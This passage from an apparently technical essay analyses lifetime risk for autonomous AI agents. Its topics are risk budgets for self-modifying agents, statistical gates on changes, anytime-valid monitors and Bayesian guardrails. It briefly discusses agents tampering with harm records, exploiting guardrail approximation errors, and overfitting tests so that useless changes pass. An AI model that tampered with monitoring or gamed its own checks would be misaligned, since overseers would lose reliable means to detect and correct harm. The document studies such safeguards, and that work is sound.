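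A falling hazard also does not prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task. The hazard of the possibly perfect agent similarly falls without any change in the agent. In METR's data, tasks of similar length do differ widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

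Measuring task length in human time causes a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard also looks low wherever extra length adds little difficulty, so some of the hazard curve's shape may come from how length is measured.

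In the data Ord used in 2025, horizons were doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have kept improving rapidly since then and have become harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a separate check of METR's method, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because it is hard to estimate how long the tasks take people. If the shape value of 0.6 also applies to a model with a 16-hour horizon, that model reaches 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under a constant hazard.

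These figures measure success at tasks, not the risk of harm per day of operation. A failure is often just a program that doesn't work, and an agent may delete someone's files while completing a task successfully. A time horizon also measures how hard a task is rather than how long an agent can run. METR, for example, regards a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

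The agent service works the same way. Each episode is a new task, so any decline in hazard within one episode starts over in the next. If every episode carries the same independent risk, the simple formula gives the half-life of the service's record, even if k is 0.6 within each episode.

### Does any nonzero risk make catastrophe inevitable?

Some writers argue that advanced AI must end in disaster because no system is perfectly safe. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he says is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keep it that way "for a hundred years or more".

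*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how experts argue about AI risk, breaks this case into premises. They include the claims that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance, that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it.

Even if all three are true, they show only that the hazard is never exactly zero, and a hazard can stay above zero forever and still have a small total. If it is one in a thousand in the first year and halves every year after that, the risk over all time is about 0.2 per cent. Showing that catastrophe is almost sure requires hazards with an infinite total, for example because they never fall below some fixed level.

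Yampolskiy gives a reason to expect this in the same interview. He agrees that defenders can keep up for a while but says they cannot do so indefinitely, because the gap in ability becomes too large and an attacker needs only one exploit. If AI systems keep becoming more capable and safeguards don't keep pace, the hazard would stay level or rise, and the conclusion would follow. The argument therefore depends mainly on a forecast about safeguards, and only a little on the impossibility of perfect software. When the host of another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), asked about a 99 per cent chance of extinction, Yampolskiy answered that the number stands for the impossibility of control and was not meant as a precise percentage.

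*Designing for perpetual control* considers a related question, whether a machine that keeps modifying itself must eventually end up on an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of the available paths are safe. It must if each modification carries at least some fixed risk whatever came before, but it need not if modifications become rarer or if each one passes a stricter test than the last. The essay quotes Yampolskiy, who describes the goal as guaranteeing that each new version is "just as safe" as the one before. For an endless series of versions, that goal is too weak unless the risk is already zero, because equal nonzero risks add up to infinity. Each version has to be safer than the last by enough to keep the total finite.

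Yampolskiy sometimes makes a different claim, about what risk people should accept. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that the best possible result is "safer" AI that is never completely safe, and that safety cannot be partial where humanity's existence is at stake. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which he wrote with Tam Hunt, likewise rejects merely probabilistic confidence when the stakes are so high. Someone can judge a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction intolerable, but that judgement does not make extinction more likely.

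Hunt and Yampolskiy cite Ord's *The Precipice* to support their view that AI has to be safe in every future decade, but Ord's own conclusion is milder. According to the passages collected in *What is existential security*, he calls zero risk "an impossible target" and wants humanity to reduce its risk to a low level and then keep lowering it. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46 per cent.

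Ord thinks that keeping up such a decline could be easier than it seems, because some measures lower the risk in many later periods at once. For an agent, removing a flaw shared across episodes lowers the hazard in every later episode, whereas having a person review today's actions lowers it only today. New tools and new kinds of request raise the hazard, so it falls only if repairs lower it faster.

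Ord's requirement that risk keep falling is strict only if the future has no end. *What is existential security* points out that if humanity faces a final limit in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 per cent. Most agents will stop much sooner. If the operator is sure to retire the agent service within 20 years, a constant risk of 1.4 in ten billion per episode keeps the total at about 1 per cent. An operator who hasn't set a date cannot calculate this total, and needs either a latest possible date or a risk that keeps falling.

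## Dividing a fixed risk budget over endless decisions

An operator can also fix a lifetime risk budget δ and divide it among the agent's decisions. A finite budget can cover infinitely many decisions if the shares shrink fast enough.

### Ways to divide the budget

A simple schedule gives decision k the share δ/[k(k+1)]. This equals δ/k − δ/(k+1), so when the first K shares are added, all but the first and last terms cancel, leaving δ − δ/(K+1). With δ = 0.05, the first decision gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the hundredth about five in a million. After a hundred decisions, about 0.0005 remains for all later ones.

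If the operator knows that there will be at most 100 decisions, equal shares give the later ones more than the endless schedule does. Each decision gets 0.0005, about a hundred times the endless schedule's hundredth share, but nothing is left for a 101st decision. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes this drawback of equal shares when the number of tests is unknown. Halving the share each time (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) covers an endless list, but the hundredth share is about 4 × 10⁻³², far too small for most purposes.

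Statisticians call this method alpha-spending and use it to limit the chance of even one false discovery in a series of tests. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study endless series and note that the limit holds no matter how the tests depend on one another. They also show that when a test makes a discovery, later tests can reuse its share of the budget. The limit still holds because a real discovery is not an error, and after a false one the series already contains the error that the budget was meant to prevent. In their simulations, reusing the budget made little difference unless the real discoveries came early.

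The guarantee fails if the schedule restarts without anyone noticing, for example because a server crash resets the counter. Suppose the schedule restarts every month with a new budget of 0.05. If the months are independent and each uses its full budget, the chance of at least one error is 46 per cent within a year and approaches one as the months continue. An operator who has to restart can keep the guarantee by giving the r-th period a total budget of δ/[r(r+1)].

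Failed and abandoned attempts also have to count against the budget. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a bad candidate with a one-in-four chance of passing a check. With three independent attempts, it passes at least once with probability 37/64, or 58 per cent. The monitoring method in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) counts even results that the operator discards against the budget, because otherwise the operator could keep trying until a result looked good.

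### Testing changes to an agent

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and divide an error budget among the tests. Here the event to avoid is adopting a change that doesn't raise the agent's expected score on a chosen measure. Their procedure has five steps:

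1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects a candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The system gives the attempt a number k and permanently reserves its share α(k), before anyone sees the results.
4. The system compares the two versions on fresh evidence. It adopts the candidate only if the test succeeds at level α(k). Some tests allow repeated checks as results arrive, by Ville's inequality.
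5. It records the attempt, including a failed or interrupted one, and continues from whichever version is now in place.

The agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with δ = 0.05. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the current version over 25,000 paired comparisons, so the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better in development. On fresh evidence, only the candidate was right in 401 cases and only the current version was right in 405, so the system kept the current version.

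Requiring a real improvement each time also prevents slow decline. If a test only checks that each new version is not much worse than the last, performance can fall by half a point at each of twenty approvals, or ten points in total. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem, known as bio-creep. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error guarantees, while two policies with guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the useful changes.

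### The trajectory theorem

The theorem of Wu and colleagues keeps the probability of ever adopting a non-improving change to at most δ under two conditions. First, given everything that happened before attempt k, a candidate that is not an improvement must pass with probability at most α(k). Second, the values α(k) must add up to at most δ in every run.

To prove this, let F(k) be the event that attempt k adopts a non-improving change. The history before the test already determines whether the candidate is an improvement, although nobody knows the answer. If it is, F(k) cannot happen; otherwise, F(k) has probability at most α(k) given that history. Averaging over histories shows that the probability of F(k) is at most the expected value of α(k). By the union bound, the probability that at least one F(k) happens is at most the sum of these expected values, which is the expected total of the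 shares α(k) and therefore at most δ.

The proof allows each candidate, and its share of the risk budget, to depend on every earlier result. But the test has to be valid given the past, and it isn't if the agent has already seen the test data. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless variants on some data and submits the best one for a 5 per cent test on the same data. If the variants' results are independent, the best one has a 99.4 per cent chance of passing.

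If the scoring method stays the same and adoption is the only way the agent changes, the theorem also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's true expected score never falls. The test conditions still have to match real use. Lu proves a similar bound for a limited number of attempts and adds an allowance for the difference between test conditions and real use.

### What the controlled experiments found

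Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the budget using a program that estimates areas under curves. Each change altered how finely the program divided the curve. The score was the share of 36 test functions on which the program came within a set tolerance of the right answer. They simulated 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

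| Policy | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes a short screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Test each screened candidate at 5 per cent | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Divide a total of 5 per cent among the tests | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Testing helped here, but dividing the budget did not improve on an ordinary 5 per cent test. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone made only improving changes. The first three policies all reached 60.96 per cent, and the divided budget used about three times as many comparisons as screening.

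The budget made more difference in four simulations with artificial gains and losses. Under the divided budget, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of trajectories contained a non-improving change, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when every test used 5 per cent. However, almost all the extra errors were changes with no effect. The divided budget also lowered final scores in all four simulations. In the two where the largest available gain was 0.10, trajectories contained about 0.3 useful changes each under the divided budget, compared with 1.3 under the ordinary test.

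These results favour the ordinary test for runs of 40 rounds, but it offers no protection over an endless run. If every candidate were useless and had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, 87 per cent of 40-round runs would contain at least one error, and an endless run would almost surely contain one. The simulated error rates were much lower, partly because screening removed many useless candidates before the test.

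### Test error and physical hazard

A shrinking share makes a test stricter, and a stricter test needs more evidence. Suppose a candidate raises the average score by μ, on a scale from zero to one. For a simple test at level α, Wu and colleagues show that the candidate passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

The table shows roughly how many comparisons this requires for a gain of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of passing, with δ = 0.05.

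| Schedule | First test | Hundredth test | Millionth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 100 tests | 3,700 | 3,700 | Not covered |
| Halving shares | 2,400 | 20,100 | 139 million |
| δ/[k(k+1)] | 2,400 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

If the kth test gets a risk share of δ/[k(k+1)], the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of k, so the millionth test needs about four times as many as the first. This growth is manageable as long as the gains stay the same size. If the gains halve, each test needs four times as many comparisons.

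Collecting more evidence makes a test less likely to be wrong but doesn't make an action less dangerous. If the agent service had to keep within the same schedule, its constant one-in-a-million risk per episode would exceed that episode's share of the budget from episode 224 onward, about half an hour after starting. By the millionth episode, on day 100, the risk would be 20 million times the share. To stay within the budget, the service's engineers would have to make the agent 20 million times safer by then, and keep making it safer forever.

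A budget for test errors therefore doesn't limit the agent's lifetime risk of a violation. The agent service would almost surely commit a violation even if it never changed and so used none of that budget. A change can also raise the average score while introducing a rare fault that deletes files, and accepting that change would not be a test error because the score did improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

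### When acceptances dry up

If the evidence per test has a fixed limit, the shares eventually become too small for any result to pass. Suppose each test consists of ten comparisons, and a useless candidate wins each one with probability one half. It wins all ten with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. With δ = 0.05, the seventh share is 0.00089, so from the seventh test onward even ten wins out of ten would not pass. With 45 comparisons per test, a perfect result would still pass at the millionth test.

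Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. They assume that no set of results is ever more than C times as likely under the actual candidate as under a useless one. A test that accepts a useless candidate with probability at most α(k) then accepts the actual candidate with probability at most Cα(k). The expected number of acceptances over the whole run is therefore at most Cδ, so acceptances almost surely stop.

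With at most 512 win-or-lose comparisons per test, C can be as large as 2^512, which makes Cδ a 153-digit number, too large to give a useful date. Acceptances become rare much sooner. In the artificial simulations, which had this limit, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 29 per cent chance of passing at the 5 per cent level but only a 4.6 per cent chance at the tenth share. No other test with the same limit could have raised the chance at the tenth share above 14.6 per cent.

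The result does not apply if later tests can use more evidence, and Wu and colleagues stress that a limit on lifetime error doesn't by itself force every system to stop improving. Progress can also stop for other reasons. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools, and finds that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit performance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) points out that if the underlying language model stays fixed, such tests can only select among behaviours the model can already produce.

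### Summable risk and unlimited useful change

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a system can keep the sum of its risks finite while accepting useful changes forever. A *gate* accepts or rejects each proposed change to the system's parameters. Let d(n) be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if the proposal is unsafe, and t(n) the probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all d(n) to be finite and the sum of all t(n) to be infinite.

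These requirements conflict when a gate classifies proposals by their measured features and safe and unsafe proposals can have the same features. A stricter threshold keeps out more unsafe proposals but also rejects more safe ones. Scrivens shows that t(n) is at most C × d(n)^β, where C and β depend on how the two groups overlap and β is below one. If d(n) is at most 1/n² and β is 2/3, then t(n) is at most C/n^(4/3), so the sum of t(n) over all n is finite. The sum is also finite for any schedule c/n^p with p above one, if very strong evidence of safety is rare enough.

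Scrivens makes an exception for schedules that shrink more slowly but still have a finite total, such as 1/(n ln² n). A classifier with such a schedule may be able to meet both requirements. Tian and Ramdas found a similar distinction for statistical tests in 2019 and recommended slower schedules of this kind. In their model, with normally distributed data, power-law schedules give a finite expected number of true discoveries.

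Even where the exception applies, useful changes become very rare. Suppose the measured features of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best gate that accepts 1 per cent of unsafe proposals accepts about 9 per cent of safe ones. If it accepts one unsafe proposal in a million, it accepts only 87 safe ones in a million. Over a million steps with a total risk of 1, Scrivens puts the classifier's limit at about 87 accepted improvements, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all safe proposals. Both figures assume that every proposal is safe, so the actual numbers would be lower.

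The total risk of 1 in this comparison is a sum of error rates, not a probability. If every proposal were unsafe and the errors were independent, the classifier would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If the error rates summed to 0.05, its limit would be only about 8 accepted improvements.

The conflict depends on evidence staying limited, as in Wu and colleagues' result. If the gate could take 23 independent measurements of each proposal, each as informative as the first, it could accept about half of the safe proposals but only one in a million of the unsafe ones. That would match the verifier's 500,000. Measuring the same parameters again would not help, so the new evidence would have to come from running the changed system. Running an unsafe change could itself cause harm, unless the gate runs it in a simulator.

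*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested eighteen classifiers on a simulated robot controller, and none met both requirements. One accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes on average. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. These experiments illustrate the two ways a gate can fail, but a run of 500 steps cannot show whether an endless sum is finite.

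In a theoretical paper, Scrivens says that summable risk makes a system "almost surely safe", which is stronger than the condition supports. With summable risks, the system almost surely accepts only finitely many unsafe changes. If the errors are also independent and none is certain, it has a positive chance of never accepting any. That chance can be small, for example at most 0.005 per cent if every proposal is unsafe and the risks add up to 10. Elsewhere in the paper, Scrivens correctly says the condition ensures a positive probability of no unsafe acceptance.

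### How a verifier avoids the conflict

Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller that is known to be safe and accepts only changes small enough to keep it safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by one unit moves the path by at most 10 metres. Then any change of less than 0.05 units is safe. In general, if the safety margin is m and the behaviour changes by at most L per unit of parameter change, the verifier accepts every change smaller than m/L. It never accepts an unsafe change, and it accepts a constant share of the safe ones.

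This requires an already verified starting controller, a margin above zero and a correct upper limit L. The guarantee also covers only a fixed list of scenarios. Scrivens proves values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but only estimates them for language models. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe. However, "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value, a condition that a harmful model could easily meet.

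The system's improvement is also limited, even if it accepts infinitely many changes, because every accepted change lies within the same small region around the starting controller. The system can never do better than the best point in that region. In one experiment, a controller had moved 95 per cent of the permitted distance after improving by about 3 per cent.

To go further, the system has to verify a new starting point and draw a new region around it, which Scrivens calls *ball chaining*. In a test on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the system moved to a new region 42 times in 200 steps and Scrivens detected no safety violations, though the limits L were again estimates. Each move needs a new check of the margin and of L. If every check has even a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving an unsafe region, the risks again add up to infinity. The operator needs a schedule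 such as δ/[k(k+1)] for the checks themselves, or a proof that they cannot make this mistake.

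## Bounds that hold at every step at once

An operator who checks an agent's record after every episode could divide an error budget among the checks, as in the last section, but the checks would become ever stricter. Ville's inequality avoids this because it bounds the probability that a running score ever crosses a fixed threshold, however often the operator checks.

### A game that never favours the gambler

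Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, cannot go into debt and can only place bets that are fair or unfavourable. The gambler may use all earlier results to choose each bet. Let M(t) be the gambler's wealth after t rounds. It is never negative, and its expected value after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. A process with these two properties is a *nonnegative supermartingale*.

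By Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/δ is at most δ:

P(M(t) ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 1/δ. Quitting can't make the game favourable, so the expected wealth at any fixed time is still at most 1. If q is the probability that the gambler has reached the target by then, the expected wealth is at least q/δ, so q is at most δ. This holds for every time, and therefore for the whole game. For example, a gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin has a 1/128 chance of reaching 128, which equals the bound.

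An ordinary significance test has no such protection. At the 5 per cent level, it has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true claim if engineers look at the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If they look after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19 per cent, and it approaches one as they keep collecting data and testing. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which uses Ville's inequality to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, draws the same contrast.

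### A monitor for the violation rate

Suppose a supplier claims that an agent's violation rate is 0.001 per episode, and the operator fears that it is 0.01. The operator can bet against the claim. After each episode, the operator multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by the probability of the result at the feared rate divided by its probability at the claimed rate. A violation multiplies the score by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a clean episode multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. At the claimed rate, the expected factor is

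0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 ≈ 1,

so the bet is fair. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes this likelihood ratio as the simplest score of its kind. If the alarm sounds at 100, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 1 per cent. The episodes don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a violation never exceeds 0.001 given the record so far.

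If the feared rate is correct, the alarm takes about 390 episodes on average. The logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0141 per episode, which would bring it to ln 100 after about 330 episodes and about three violations. The average wait is longer because the score rises only at violations and usually jumps past 100. A third violation triggers the alarm if it comes by episode 257, and a fourth if it comes by episode 512.

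The monitor limits false alarms, but not the harm done before the alarm sounds, so it can't protect against an irreversible first violation.

The monitor can also miss rates between the two it compares, because the score tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 0.0039. At a rate of 0.002, an agent with 10,000 episodes a day commits 20 violations a day, twice as many as the supplier claimed, but the alarm has less than a 9 per cent chance of ever sounding. The operator can cover this case by putting half of the starting stake on a second bet, with a feared rate of 0.002. That bet would raise the alarm after about 13,700 episodes, and the limit on false alarms would stay at 1 per cent.

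These scores suit audits in which each step depends on the results so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test case after seeing the earlier results and stop at any time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a deployed classifier's stated probabilities are accurate. The claim under test may also rest on an assumption that could fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that if the assumption holds throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm limit rises from a to a + δ. The proof stops updating the score when the assumption first fails.

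### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

A guardrail estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a guardrail can do this without knowing the true probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom is right. Suppose nine of ten equally credible experts consider an action harmless and the tenth puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent. The average estimate is 5 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth expert is right. The highest estimate is always a safe upper bound, but relying on it lets a single expert with implausible views veto any action. They therefore look for theories that are cautious but still plausible.

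The guardrail starts with a list of theories, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as observations arrive. The paper proves a guarantee that holds in the limit and a bound that holds at every step at once.

The limit guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, that the theories are distinct, and that the true theory is on the list with a positive weight. The weight of the true theory then tends to one almost surely, so from some step N onward it exceeds the weight of every rival. The guardrail uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. From step N onward, this estimate is at least the true probability of harm, because the chosen theory has at least as large a product as the true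 theory and no more weight.

N varies from run to run, and the theorem sets no limit on it. Before step N, the guardrail may approve very dangerous actions. Assuming independent data is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

If the true theory isn't on the list, even the limit guarantee can fail. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories listed are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. If both start with equal weight, the ratio of the first theory's weight to the second's is 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. A lead of twelve heads makes the guardrail over 99 per cent confident in the first theory, and a lead of twelve tails makes it equally confident in the second. With probability one, both leads occur infinitely often, so the guardrail never settles on either theory.

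The all-times bound uses Ville's inequality and doesn't require independence. Each rival theory can be treated as a gambler betting against the true one, with a fortune equal to the likelihood ratio used in the monitor. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight is a weighted sum of these fortunes, so it can't rise on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the weight stays at or above 0.05 per cent forever with probability at least 95 per cent.

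The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It uses the highest harm estimate among the theories kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, so its harm estimate is never too low for any action.

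This condition is strict when there are many theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5 per cent, α must be below about 0.00005, so a very implausible theory can block an action. The operator must also choose α without knowing how much prior weight the true theory has.

Keeping implausible theories can help when an agent might tamper with the evidence. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system *records* harm. As long as the recording works, no data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

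### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses among the ten "arms" of a device. Each arm has a random set of known features, and its average reward depends on which of ten features pay, which the agent doesn't know. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations of paying features is a theory. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, but if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the device explodes and the episode ends. An episode also ends after 25 choices, or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

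Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used a weighted average of the theories' harm estimates. The guardrail based on the limit guarantee was also very cautious, even though the game violated its assumptions.

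With a large α, the estimate was an upper bound more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true chance of exploding was 50 per cent, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

Bengio and colleagues also included a guardrail that used the true theory. It almost never allowed an explosion when its risk limit was small enough, but explosions were common at a limit of 10 per cent per action. They note that if every action had a 10 per cent risk, the risk over 25 actions would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions within 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent per action.

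An estimate that is never too low therefore doesn't limit lifetime risk unless the limits on individual actions also have a finite total. If C(k) is the limit for action k, the chance of any harm over the whole run is at most

δ + C(1) + C(2) + C(3) + …

The first term covers runs in which an estimate is too low. With δ at 1 per cent and limits that add up to 1 per cent, the lifetime risk is at most 2 per cent. But if the risk of every available action stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the guardrail will eventually reject them all, and the agent will stop working.

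Realistic lists of theories are far too large for the exact calculation, so a working guardrail would have to use a neural network to approximate it. The theorems don't cover the errors in that approximation. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for these errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them.

### Danger scores that do not rise

Ville's inequality can also bound the risk of a physical system. Engineers give each state a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the score never rises on average while the system is safe, it behaves like the gambler's wealth, and the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the score of the starting state. Such a score is called a *barrier certificate*. It allows some risk, unlike the refuted barrier theorem, which was meant to guarantee safety with probability one.

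Suppose a purchasing agent starts with a reserve of 10 units. Each day the reserve grows by one unit with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one with probability 0.4, and the violation is running out of money. A suitable score for a reserve of x units is (2/3)^x, because its expected value the next day is

0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x.

The starting score is (2/3)^10, so the chance of ever running out is at most about 1.7 per cent. The agent could take a loss on any day, but its reserve tends to grow, so the risk of running out falls over time. If gains and losses were equally likely, the reserve would almost surely run out, and no certificate could give a bound below 100 per cent.

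In many systems, engineers can only show that the score rises by at most c per step on average. The chance of leaving the safe set within H steps is then at most the starting score plus cH. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) gives this bound for the case of a fixed safe set. If the starting score is 0.01 and c is 0.00001, the bound is 2 per cent after 1,000 steps. After 99,000 steps, or just under ten days at 10,000 steps a day, it reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to Kushner (1967) and its use for finite-horizon safety to Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012).

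A bound that grows with the horizon may reflect a poor choice of score rather than real danger. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of continuous-time systems, if the true probability of staying safe exceeds the required level by any margin, some polynomial score proves it. The result covers only a finite horizon and assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the safe set has a regular boundary.

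### Why the horizon is usually finite

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) limits its guarantees to a fixed number of steps because unbounded disturbances eventually push a system out of its safe set with probability one. The risk at each step never falls below some fixed level, as with the car that almost surely leaves its lane. The purchasing agent avoids this only because its reserve can grow without limit.

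The method requires that from every safe state, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − p, so the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − p)^H. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of safety over 1,000 steps this way, p has to be at most about one in 100,000.

Engineers rarely know the exact distribution of the disturbances, so Mestres and colleagues give several ways to check the condition with less information. One uses only the mean and variance of the safety margin at the next step. For p at one in 100,000, the mean has to be at least 316 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 4.3 if the engineers knew the margin was normally distributed. Another way uses samples of past disturbances, but its guarantee holds only with high confidence.

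A controller that limits the risk at each step can still allow a large risk over time. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the probability of staying safe throughout a coming window, such as the next hour. Its rule limits how fast this probability may fall on average, and requires it to rise if it drops below 1 − ε. If the system starts above that level and the controller always follows the rule, then at every moment the coming window is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

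The bound applies at every moment but covers only one window at a time, so risk can still build up across windows. The controller must also be able to follow the rule after a violation, which is doubtful if the violation is irreversible.

### Monitoring a learned danger score

Engineers often train a neural network to produce the danger score, and they may be unable to prove that the score never rises on average in the real system. For example, a score trained in a simulated warehouse may be wrong after someone moves the shelves. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the score while the system runs.

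Their monitor bets that the score will rise. At each step it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ × (change in the danger score),

where it chooses λ before seeing the change. If the score doesn't rise on average, the expected factor is at most one. The monitor keeps λ at or below 1/B so that its wealth can't become negative, and bets more when the score has recently been rising. An alarm at a wealth of 1/α is false with probability at most α in each episode.

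An alarm means the certificate no longer fits the data, not that the system is about to become unsafe. A correct certificate with a starting score of 0.02 still allows a 2 per cent chance of leaving the safe set, and the system can leave without triggering the monitor.

Cao and colleagues also let the operator demand stronger evidence early in an episode, so that brief disturbances don't cause alarms. In their standard setting of 400 steps, the alarm level starts about 55 times higher than it ends. Lowering it at the start would give earlier warnings, but they show that the limit on false alarms could then fail.

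The monitor restarts in every episode, so over an endless series of episodes false alarms can still be almost certain. To limit them over the whole run, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed error budget among the episodes, for example by giving each episode half the share of the one before. The alarm level then rises from one episode to the next, so the monitor may miss more faults.

In tests on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions, the alarms triggered a preset intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitor added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

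### Limiting errors among released answers

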